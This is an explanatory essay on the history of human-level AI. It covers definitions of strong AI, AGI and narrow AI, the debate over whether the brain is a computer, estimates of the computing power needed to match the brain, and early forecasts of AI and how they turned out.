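# Human-level AI as a near-term goal, and why researchers turned to narrow AI

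## What do strong AI, AGI and narrow AI mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do things people need intelligence to do. John McCarthy, who helped to found the field, defined it in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines". His definition leaves open how much of human intelligence a machine should have. Some researchers have wanted a machine with the whole range of human intellectual ability, but since the 1970s most have built programs that do a single job well, such as playing chess or recognising faces.

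The Stanford computer scientist Nils Nilsson recalled in *Eye on the Prize* (1995) that AI's main early goal was to build programs with "the general problem-solving abilities of humans". The emphasis then moved to what he called performance programs, which were skilled only in particular areas. He thought the field was about to turn back towards general programs, which would use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since made the general aim central to AI again. People still disagree about whether it is realistic for the near future, partly because writers use the same terms differently.

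### Strong and weak AI

Engineers usually use "strong AI" to mean the attempt to mechanise human-level intelligence, and "weak AI" to mean building programs that help people think. Nilsson used the terms this way. In this sense, a program that suggests diagnoses to a doctor is weak AI, however good its suggestions are.

The philosopher John Searle gave the terms different meanings when he introduced them in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Weak AI was the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, because it lets researchers state and test their hypotheses more precisely. Strong AI was the claim that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" and literally understands things. Searle had no objection to weak AI, but he argued against strong AI with a thought experiment, the Chinese Room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, is locked in a room with batches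 of Chinese writing and English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and hands back answers indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. He argued that a computer running a program does only what he does in the room, so it understands nothing either.

Philosophers have disputed the argument ever since. It assumes that the answers are perfect, so it limits what we can say about what is going on inside a machine, but not what the machine could do. A machine could do all human intellectual work and still lack a mind by Searle's standard. Conversely, a program that truly understood short stories about restaurants (his example) and nothing else would be strong AI in his sense, though far less able than a person.

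The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes the question of whether machines can think at all from the question of whether their intelligence can approach or surpass the human level. Working researchers mostly care about the level. According to *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of the AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, most of them assume that machines could act intelligently and don't mind whether the result is called real thought or a simulation. The chapter compares the dispute to asking whether machines can swim. Submarines move through water, and it makes no difference to naval engineers that English speakers don't call this swimming.

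The textbook calls the claim that machines could act as if they were intelligent the "weak AI hypothesis". A machine that matched people at every intellectual task would therefore confirm what philosophers call weak AI, even though engineers would call the machine strong AI. Some writers also use "weak AI" to mean narrow AI, as the glossary in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) does. From here on, "strong AI" means a machine that matches human intellectual ability in general, whether or not it has a mind. Searle's sense is always labeled with his name.

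### Where the term AGI came from

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a newer name for much the same thing, an AI system with roughly human breadth and level of ability. Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the phrase in a 1997 article on military technologies. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and could be used in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence.

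Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, arrived at the same phrase independently a few years later. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates this to 2001. Ben Goertzel remembers it as "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*. He and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on building machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew was too controversial, so he emailed friends for better ideas. Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but thought it was better than the alternatives.

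One alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using for nearly the same idea. Goertzel and Pennachin objected that its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built existing systems such as Deep Blue, a computer that played chess very well. They also objected that philosophers already used "strong AI" in Searle's sense. "General" was also attractive because it recalled the g factor, the general mental ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests.

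A minority of researchers took up the term "AGI", before companies adopted it as a goal, because by the 1990s "artificial intelligence" no longer implied general intelligence. That decade included an AI winter, a period when money and interest fall away after disappointed expectations. Goertzel told George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that anyone who even spoke of building a machine that really thinks came across as "a nutcase". This is one man's recollection, and he had a cause to promote, but it fits the account in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, in which the term caught on among computer scientists frustrated with the direction of their field.

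AGI has never had a settled definition. The book that Goertzel and Pennachin edited described AGI systems as having some self-understanding and self-control, and as able to solve varied problems in varied contexts and learn to solve new ones that were unknown to them when they were built. OpenAI's 2018 charter instead describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet either description without meeting the other, and there is no agreed test for AGI. "General" also cannot mean unlimited because, as Goertzel points out, every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

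### Breadth and level

A narrow AI system does one task, or a small family of tasks, whatever its skill at them. Narrow does not mean feeble. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, therefore rate systems on two separate scales. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks a system can do to a given standard. Performance, or level, is how its results on a task compare with people's. They divide level into five grades:

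- *emerging*: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- *competent*: at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the skill
- *expert*: at least the 90th percentile
- *exceptional*: at least the 99th percentile
- *superhuman*: better than every human

Some familiar systems fall on the two scales roughly as follows.

| System | Breadth | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Narrow (arithmetic) | Superhuman |
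| MYCIN, an expert system | Narrow (bacterial infections) | Near expert |
| Deep Blue, a chess computer | Narrow (chess) | Exceptional |
| Stockfish, a later chess program | Narrow (chess) | Superhuman |
| ChatGPT in 2023 | General | Emerging at most tasks, competent at some |
| Astra, a 2026 language model | General | Uneven, expert at some tasks and lower at others |

Musser uses the calculator as an example of a machine that is superhuman but narrow. Morris and colleagues do not count it as AI, but it shows that a machine can have a high level of performance with very little breadth.

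MYCIN comes from symbolic AI, in which programmers write rules by hand for handling symbols that stand for things and facts. It was an expert system, a symbolic program that applies a specialist's rules in one field. MYCIN's makers drew its rules from interviews with diagnosticians, and the program applied them to descriptions of patients' symptoms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts its skill close to that of human experts, but only within its field. MYCIN had no rules for other problems, such as a broken leg.

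Most recent AI systems use machine learning, a set of methods that fit a program's behaviour to data instead of having programmers write it by hand. A neural network is a program of this kind made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections. A large language model (LLM) is a large neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve problems.

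A system's breadth depends on what it can do after training, and the training task is a poor guide to that. Predicting the next word sounds as narrow as playing chess, yet a model trained to do it can handle an open-ended range of requests. Musser reports an explanation from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who says that a model has to learn a good deal about the world, as well as grammar, to predict text well.

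In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals "emerging AGI", competent at short essays and simple coding but still at the lowest grade for most tasks, including mathematics. That rating is now out of date, because Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, performs at a much higher level. Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he could not do himself, but does it faster. Since Goertzel is a specialist, that comparison puts Astra high on the performance scale, although he also finds that it lacks a creative spark. OpenAI has suggested that AGI may have arrived with Astra or may be imminent, but other researchers dispute this.

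Such disputes are partly about which scale counts. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGI because they could discuss almost any topic and attempt almost any kind of task. Morris and colleagues replied that AGI must also reach a certain level of performance, so a model that can write code but does not reliably get it right is not yet good enough. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires both breadth and performance. Others reserve the term for a machine that outdoes every human, but the better word for that is superintelligence, which means AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields.

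Both scales are less clear-cut than the table suggests. Breadth comes in degrees, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, cited in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), object that a simple choice between "narrow" and "general" hides them. They propose five grades instead. Level depends on which people a system is compared with. Morris and colleagues use adults who already have the relevant skill. Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The same program would usually look better against that sample, since most adults cannot write software or read a legal contract with ease. The term "human-level" does not specify the comparison group, and it usually excludes physical abilities. Under Morris and colleagues' definition, a system does not need to be able to cook or lay bricks to count as AGI, though such abilities would make it more general.

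### Agents and tools

How much a system does on its own is separate from its breadth and level. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) treat autonomy, the capacity to act without external direction, and generality as two of four properties that agents have in varying degrees. Their examples include a Waymo self-driving car, which is a fairly narrow agent. Tool AI, by contrast, supplies answers or analysis and leaves people to choose and act.

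The same language model can serve as a tool or an agent. It is a tool when a lawyer asks it to summarise a contract, and an agent when the lawyer gives it an email account and tells it to negotiate the contract. Morris and colleagues stress that greater ability makes more autonomy possible but does not require it, so people could build an AGI and choose not to let it act alone.

### Possible, close, or worth aiming at

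"Is AGI a realistic near-term goal?" runs three questions together. People who answer it often have only one of them in mind.

AGI is possible if a machine could, in principle, do what human brains do. How close it is depends on what present systems can do, how fast they are improving and which definition is used. Musser notes that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential abilities. Forecasters who agree on every fact about a system can still give different dates for AGI because they define it differently.

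Whether AGI is worth aiming at is a question about values and alternatives. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) objects to AGI as a goal, and a person could accept that objection while expecting AGI next year. *Keep the Future Human* goes further and calls on people not to build AGI or superintelligence, and to build controllable tools instead. That position is urgent only if AGI is possible and fairly near. Many others have doubted the goal for the opposite reason, because they thought AGI was too far off to be worth spending a career on.

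Evidence on one of these points often has little bearing on the others. A forecaster in 1965 promised a thinking machine within twenty years, and none came. The failure was evidence against the forecaster's timeline, but it did not show that such a machine was impossible or that nobody should want one.

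## Is the brain a large computer, and would that make human-level AI a matter of size?

The simplest reason to think a machine could match human intellect is that the brain, a physical object, already produces it. From the 1940s, many scientists went further and thought the brain was a kind of computer. If they were right, human-level AI might need only a big enough machine, and engineers could estimate when one would become affordable. Several people made such estimates, and some of their hardware forecasts were fairly accurate, but the hardware alone did not produce human-level intelligence.

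### From neurons to "giant brains"

In 1943, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published a theory of the brain as a logical machine. Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, credits them with being the first to use the mathematical idea of computation to explain how a brain could produce a mind. Biologists already believed that a neuron, or nerve cell, either sends a full electrical pulse or sends none, just as a statement is either true or false. McCulloch and Pitts let each pulse stand for a true statement, so that a network of neurons could carry out logic.

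Their idealised neuron works in equal time steps and has some inputs that excite it and others that inhibit it. It fires if, in the previous step, the number of exciting pulses reached a fixed threshold and no inhibiting pulse arrived. For example, a neuron might have two exciting inputs, A and B, where 1 stands for a pulse and 0 for none.

| A | B | Total | Threshold of 2 | Threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
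| 0 | 0 | 0 | silent | silent |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | silent | fires |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | silent | fires |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | fires | fires |

The neuron computes AND with a threshold of 2, since it fires only when both inputs do, and OR with a threshold of 1. Inhibition makes NOT possible. If A excites a neuron with a threshold of 1 and B inhibits it, the neuron fires for "A and not B". Combinations of AND, OR and NOT give every other logical operation.

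McCulloch and Pitts used such networks to explain mental events. For example, a cold object that touches the skin very briefly can feel hot, and they drew a small network only as a possible mechanism for this illusion. Its "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor fires, or if the cold receptor fires once and then stops. The connections in their networks were fixed. They knew that real connections change as an animal learns, but they argued that a fixed network could always reproduce the behavior of a changing one.

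Piccinini shows that McCulloch and Pitts did not prove their networks could compute everything a Turing machine can, though people often say they did. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an imaginary computer with an unlimited paper tape. McCulloch and Pitts stated, without proof, that a network would need a tape to do that much. The logician Stephen Kleene later showed that the networks alone match a weaker class of machine, with a fixed number of internal states. Such a machine cannot check, for example, whether the brackets in an arbitrarily long formula balance. This difference matters little in practice, because no real computer has unlimited memory either.

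Computer designers took up the theory sooner than biologists did. The mathematician John von Neumann used it in 1945 to describe the design of an early electronic computer, the EDVAC. According to Communications of the ACM's *Conjoined Twins*, he called the machine's logical switches "neurons", its parts "organs" and its internal store "memory", the only one of the three terms that still sounds normal. Edmund Berkeley's *Giant Brains* (1949), the first popular book on computers, took the comparison much further. For Berkeley, a mechanical brain was any machine that handled information, moved it from one part to another and flexibly controlled the order of its operations. His readers could build one at home from two light bulbs, some relays and two paper-tape readers.

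Computers already met Berkeley's standard for thinking in 1949, and a larger one would presumably think more. Turing set a much harder standard in 1950, when he asked whether a machine could pass for a person in written conversation. He expected writing the program to be the main difficulty.

Von Neumann made his own detailed comparison of the brain and the computer in lectures he left unfinished when he died in 1957. The figures below come from those lectures, published as *The Computer and the Brain* (von Neumann, 1958).

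| | Human brain | Computers of the 1950s |
|---|---|---|
| Active parts | About 10¹⁰ neurons | About 10⁴ vacuum tubes or transistors |
| Time for a part to respond and recover | About 10⁻² seconds | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ seconds |
| Power used by each part | About 10⁻⁹ watts | About 10⁻¹ watts (transistor) to 10 watts (tube) |
| Precision | 2 to 3 decimal digits | 10 to 12 decimal digits |

Von Neumann had named computer parts after neurons, but he came to stress how differently brains and computers work. The brain's parts were at least ten thousand times slower than a computer's, but it had a million times as many of them and they used far less power. He concluded that an efficient brain would do many things at once, while an efficient computer would do them one after another. The brain's low precision puzzled him more. Small errors grow in a long calculation, so a computer that worked to only three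 digits would soon produce nonsense. He thought the brain avoided this by taking few steps in sequence and by coding the strength of a signal as a rate of pulses, so that losing one pulse hardly changes the message. He inferred that the brain's "language" must differ a good deal from ordinary mathematics.

### Three claims that run together

The comparison with computers can carry a person through three claims without a pause:

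- The brain computes.
- A computer could therefore do what the brain does.
- A big enough computer will therefore soon do it.

If the brain computes, the case that a computer could match it is fairly strong. Turing showed that a single general-purpose machine, given enough memory and the right program, can imitate any other digital machine. If the brain is partly analog, meaning that it works with continuous quantities as well as on-off signals, a digital computer can still approximate it. Some people disagree, including the physicist Roger Penrose, who argues that human understanding of mathematics goes beyond anything a program could do. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) notes this dissent but takes it as widely accepted that a powerful enough computer could perform the brain's tasks, in the sense of turning certain inputs into certain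 outputs. Whether the computer would also have a mind in Searle's sense is a separate question.

The argument that human-level AI would come soon is much weaker. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, explained why at a 1961 panel discussion quoted in Muehlhauser (2016). Shannon agreed that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate it exactly. But he noted that a machine imitating another usually runs far more slowly than the original. He thought it more important that a computer can imitate a machine only if someone can describe that machine "exactly, and in all detail". Nobody could describe the brain this way, because scientists did not know its wiring or even how its individual components worked. Shannon wrote in 1963 that even if engineers had ten billion circuit elements, they would have no idea how to connect them.

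A person can believe that the brain is a computer and that a machine could match it, yet have no idea when one will, because faster hardware does not supply the software a machine would need.

### A literal truth, a metaphor or a quarrel over words?

Neuroscientists and philosophers still argue about whether the brain computes at all. In *Brains as computers* (2022), the neuroscientist Romain Brette argues that calling the brain a computer is a misleading metaphor. He argues that a computer is a machine someone can program, and nobody loads a program into a brain. Saying that evolution programs the brain, or that the brain programs itself by learning, uses "program" as a metaphor too. His argument has force because computers are so adaptable thanks to the separation between program and machine. The same laptop can run a chess game or tax software without changes to its hardware, whereas a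 brain learns by physically changing.

Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, replies that this objection mistakes one kind of computer for the only kind. A slide rule computes, even though nobody can program it. On his account, a physical device computes when a mechanism manipulates representations through the property that does the representing. For example, if an electronic computer represents the number 86 as a pattern of voltages, changing those voltages in the right way is computing. Warming the circuit with a hair dryer is not, because the circuit's temperature doesn't represent the number.

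Maley's best example of a brain computing is a moth's response to a hunting bat. Nerve cells in the moth's ear fire faster as the bat's calls get louder. The moth steers away from the bat when the firing rate is low, and flies erratically or folds its wings when it is high. The firing rate thus represents how near the bat is, and the moth's nerve circuits respond to that rate, so by Maley's test they compute. He thinks the computing is probably analog, because one quantity stands for another. One merit of his test is that the brain could fail it. If neuroscientists found no representations in the brain, it would not be a computer. The test's weakness, which he admits, is that researchers disagree about what counts as a representation.

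Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, in *The Brain-Computer Metaphor Debate Is Useless* (2022), argue that the dispute is only about what "computer" means. They say computer scientists use the word for any physical machinery that could in theory compute every computable function, and in that sense the brain literally is a computer. Most other people mean a manufactured device that processes its inputs in sequence, which a brain clearly is not. They advise researchers to say which sense they mean and stop debating the metaphor.

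They are right that much of the disagreement would vanish if everyone did so. Loose usage still causes problems outside the laboratory. In *The brain is a computer is a brain*, Baria and Cross (2021) compare saying that the brain is a computer to saying that "a gun is a hole-puncher", which is true under a suitable definition but bad advice for someone who needs to punch holes in paper. They also worry that people who hear that brains are computers come to trust computers as if they were brains.

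AI's prospects depend less on whether the brain is a computer than the heated argument suggests. A computer might still perform the brain's tasks by other means if Brette is right, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. If Maley is right, nobody yet has the brain's "program", and an analog brain may not have one in the usual sense.

### How many operations a second?

The speed that Shannon's proviso required could at least be estimated. The roboticist Hans Moravec began making estimates in the 1970s, when he found that his laboratory's computer was too slow even for simple stereo vision. In Moravec (2004), *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls that his adviser, John McCarthy, disagreed with him, believing that existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs.

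Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye, because scientists understood its job unusually well. By his figures, the retina detects edges and movement at a million points, ten times a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion (10⁹), instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives about 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. This last step is doubtful because it assumes that the rest of the brain does similar work at a similar density.

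A more common method starts from synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. It multiplies the number of synapses by the number of signals each receives per second, and then by the number of operations a computer needs to mimic one signal. Carlsmith, who consulted more than thirty experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second. In the simplest model, a signal adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one operation. The low figures give 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ operations per second, and the high ones give 10¹⁵. Others used the same method with different inputs, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century.

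| Estimate | Synapses | Signals per synapse per second | Operations per signal | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 1 | 10¹³ |
| Carlsmith, high | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1 | 10¹⁵ |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 (bits) | About 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil, 2005 (upper bound) | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1,000 | About 10¹⁹ |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of a million. Much of that difference comes from the firing rate, for which the evidence favours the lower figures. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but pulses use energy. Carlsmith cites a calculation that an average of 1.8 pulses a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 a second would use more than the entire body does.

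The number of operations each signal requires is harder to settle. Kurzweil later allowed a thousand, to cover complicated interactions in the branches of the receiving neuron. Carlsmith's own range, which also covers learning and the neuron's "decision" to fire, is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. A simulation that updates every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a signal arrives, needs at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom listed requirements for simulating the brain at various levels of detail, from 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³ operations a second. The highest figure is for tracking the random behaviour of single molecules.

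Physics sets a rough upper limit on the brain's computation. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so Sandberg calculates that it can perform no more than about 2 × 10²² irreversible operations a second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match the brain's performance, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ are needed. Even a sound estimate of this kind shows only how much computation would be enough, not the least that would work. Carlsmith compares it to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough to build a bridge, but a better design might use fewer.

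These uncertainties change the forecast date. Moravec's first chart showed the cost of a transistor falling a hundredfold each decade. At that pace, a millionfold error moves the forecast by thirty years.

Hardware has nonetheless reached the predicted speeds. In the mid-1980s Moravec predicted that a $10,000 computer would perform 10¹³ operations a second by about 2020 or 2030. Carlsmith notes that by 2020 a graphics chip at about that price could perform 10¹⁴. One Nvidia B200, a chip common in AI data centres in 2026, performs about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision, which Carlsmith guesses is precise enough. A data centre with 100,000 of them can perform about 4.5 × 10²⁰ operations a second, thousands of times the top of his main range of estimates for matching the brain.

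A brain-like machine would need both fast arithmetic and a way to move data to its processors quickly enough to keep them busy. If size had been the only obstacle, a machine of human ability would have been available for the price of a small car by 2020, as Moravec forecast, but no such machine existed. He was still right that the computers of the 1970s were far too weak. Robots began to drive long distances at speed only in the 1990s, when the computers available to their builders became about a hundred times faster.

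### The missing description

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* illustrates the other half of Shannon's point. It has 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of the connections between them since 1986. Simulating 302 neurons doesn't take a supercomputer, yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. The computer scientist Peter Kassan wrote in an essay for *Skeptic* that mapping is not the same as modelling. A wiring map leaves out how strongly each connection acts and how it changes.

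More data would help, though perhaps less than one might hope. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple computer chip from the 1970s. They could observe and alter every part of it, but the methods revealed only interesting patterns, not how the chip processed information. The simulation worked because its makers had an exact description of the chip. An exact description is enough to copy a machine, even if nobody understands it. People need to understand the machine when the description is incomplete and they have to decide which details to leave out.

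The Human Brain Project tried to produce the description for a human being. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said in 2009 that scientists could build a working model of the human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union made the project one of its flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over a decade. Markram had estimated that a very detailed simulation would take 10¹⁸ operations a second. The largest supercomputers reached that speed before the project ended.

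The project never produced the simulation of a whole human brain that Markram had promised. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its aims and management, and its leaders then reorganised it and played down the original goal. In 2015 Markram's group published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's brain, whereas a human brain has about 86 billion. The project closed in 2023 after spending roughly €600 million. It left detailed brain atlases, computers with brain-inspired circuits and a shared research platform called EBRAINS, all of which scientists use.

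Bad management explains part of the failure, so it is not a clean test of whether anyone can simulate a brain. It does show that a target for computing power settles little, because the target depends on how detailed the simulation must be, and nobody knew how much detail was necessary. In 2018 Markram estimated that simulating the brain molecule by molecule would take about 4 × 10²⁹ operations a second, some 400 billion times his earlier figure for a less detailed simulation.

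But Shannon's proviso applies to copying a brain, which AI researchers don't have to do. He suggested in 1961 that a machine good at recognising patterns might spread each function over many components, so that no single part had an identifiable job. Trained neural networks are much like this. Carlsmith writes that training turns computing power and data into "software you wouldn't otherwise know how to make". The people who make a network don't need a description of the finished program, and usually couldn't give one.

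This gives size a larger role than Shannon's argument alone suggests, and trained networks have become much more capable as they have grown. But the computer that has to be large is the one that trains the network. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and needed about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. A computer powerful enough to run a program as capable as a brain could therefore be far too small to train it.

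## What was predicted, and what happened?

Between 1950 and 1970, several leading figures in computing predicted when machines would match or surpass human thinkers. Those dates have passed, and people now cite the predictions as a reason to distrust anyone who says human-level AI is near. But writers have distorted some of the best-known quotations, and many researchers at the time expected human-level AI to take far longer than these figures did.

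### The famous forecasts

Most of the forecasts below come from Muehlhauser, who tracked down the original sources so that he could read them in context.

| Forecaster | Year | Claim | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | 1950 | A machine will pass for human with about 30% of questioners in a short written conversation | 2000 | Missed, though language models have since done it |
| Herbert Simon | 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | Thirty years late: Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
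| Herbert Simon | 1960 | Machines will be capable of any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed |
| I. J. Good | 1962 | Machines will tackle the hardest problems of science | 1978 | Missed |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" | Within a generation, so by the 1990s | Missed |
| I. J. Good | 1970 | A machine will far surpass any person at every intellectual activity | 1994, give or take ten years | Missed |

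Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, made his 1957 forecast in a speech he wrote with his colleague Allen Newell. They also expected a computer to prove an important new theorem and to write music that critics would value, both within ten years. Those claims are harder to judge, since people disagree about which theorems are important and which music is good. Simon came closest in the speech to forecasting human-level AI when he said that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind in a "visible future", but he gave no date.

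The mathematician Richard Bellman complained that such statements were "magnificent" but "not scientific writing". As Garvey (2018) recounts in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, Simon and Newell replied that they had a duty to alert society's leaders to developments they thought were only a decade away. Garvey argues that the promises also attracted money from ARPA, the American defence research agency. Moravec later recalled that researchers felt they couldn't promise less in a new proposal than in the last one, so they promised more. Public forecasts from people who depended on such grants may therefore have been more optimistic than their private opinions.

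Simon, at least, seems to have believed his forecasts. In an email published as *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called the 1957 forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again, but that assessment is fair only if the predicted dates hardly matter.

I. J. Good, a mathematician and codebreaker, kept revising his predicted date. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he settled on 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, he thought, building one with a baby's intelligence would take only more money, and people could educate it and ask it to design a better machine.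 By 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, sixteen years later than his 1962 estimate.

### Two misleading quotations

Simon's line about "any work that a man can do" comes from an essay on whether machines would manage companies. People often date it to 1965, when he reprinted the essay in a book, and they usually leave out the argument that followed. Simon argued that comparative advantage would determine which jobs went to machines and which to people. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) treats this as the essay's central point. Suppose a machine is a hundred times as fast as a clerk at adding up accounts but only twice as fast as a gardener at pruning roses. It makes sense to put the machine on the accounts and leave the roses to the gardener, even though the machine is faster at both.

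Simon expected the workforce to change but thought people would still have plenty to do, including jobs in rough physical surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, and some problem-solving and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind. This reading is generous, because Simon separated what machines could do "technologically" from what would make economic sense, and comparative advantage limits only the second. His prediction that machines would be capable of all human work by 1980 was still wrong.

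In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years", but he probably never said this. He denied it as soon as he saw the article and wrote a long rebuttal. The journalist, Brad Darrach, was not a careful reporter. He misspelt the name of Shakey, the robot he was writing about, and called Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that Shakey could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely manage a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach during his visit.

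Minsky did make optimistic forecasts. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime"; he died in 2016. The 1967 forecast in the table is from his own book. He later said that in 1970 he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take "four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky quoting that range dates from 1981.

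### What other researchers expected

Some researchers doubted the optimists. At the 1961 panel where Shannon explained why copying a brain would be hard, Minsky bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, head of research at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. Two years later Shannon wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Most early papers on AI gave no forecast of human-level AI, so a collection of published dates overrepresents people who made exciting predictions.

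A 1972 survey gives a better idea of ordinary opinion. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll in which 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with adult human intelligence. The percentages below come from Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, and add up to 101 because of rounding.

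| Answer in 1972 | Share | Date implied | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | By 1992 | Wrong |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 | Wrong by most definitions |
| More than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 | Could still be right |

If AGI arrived in September 2026, as OpenAI has suggested it may have, it came 54 years after the poll. The most pessimistic group, which was also the largest, would then have been right. The median answer of fifty years, or 2022, would have been only four years too early.

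The median is rough because only 63 people answered this question and the form seems to have offered no choice between 20 and 50 years. Someone who expected to wait 35 years may have ticked 50. Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for such forecasts and that he could only record opinions. Still, Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that these scientists expected a longer wait than the respondents in almost every other survey up to 2015. They also far outnumbered the famous optimists, as the best-known collection of AI forecasts contains only eleven other forecasts from before 1980.

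After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something they might see in the next few decades. In an edited version of the same collection, Muehlhauser found only three individual forecasts of it made between 1971 and 1992. Moravec made two and the AI scientist David Waltz made one, all three by extrapolating the growth of computing power.

Muehlhauser argues that the excitement about AI in the 1980s was mainly about expert systems, which companies wanted for narrow commercial tasks. He therefore disagrees with people who count that boom, and the slump that followed, as a second failed promise of human-level AI, as is often done. Some people at the time did see a repeat of the 1950s. Garvey quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who said in 1983 that the ambitions of Japan's Fifth Generation computer project were nearly identical to Simon and Newell's old claims. Muehlhauser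 accepts that the evidence is mixed, but the behaviour of senior researchers supports him. They coined the term "AI winter" at a panel in 1984 to warn colleagues against overselling. The slump was a failure of the market for expert systems, and few people had based a predicted date for human-level AI on that market.

### Always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, checked the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away against past predictions. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected 257 predictions about AI from literature published since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

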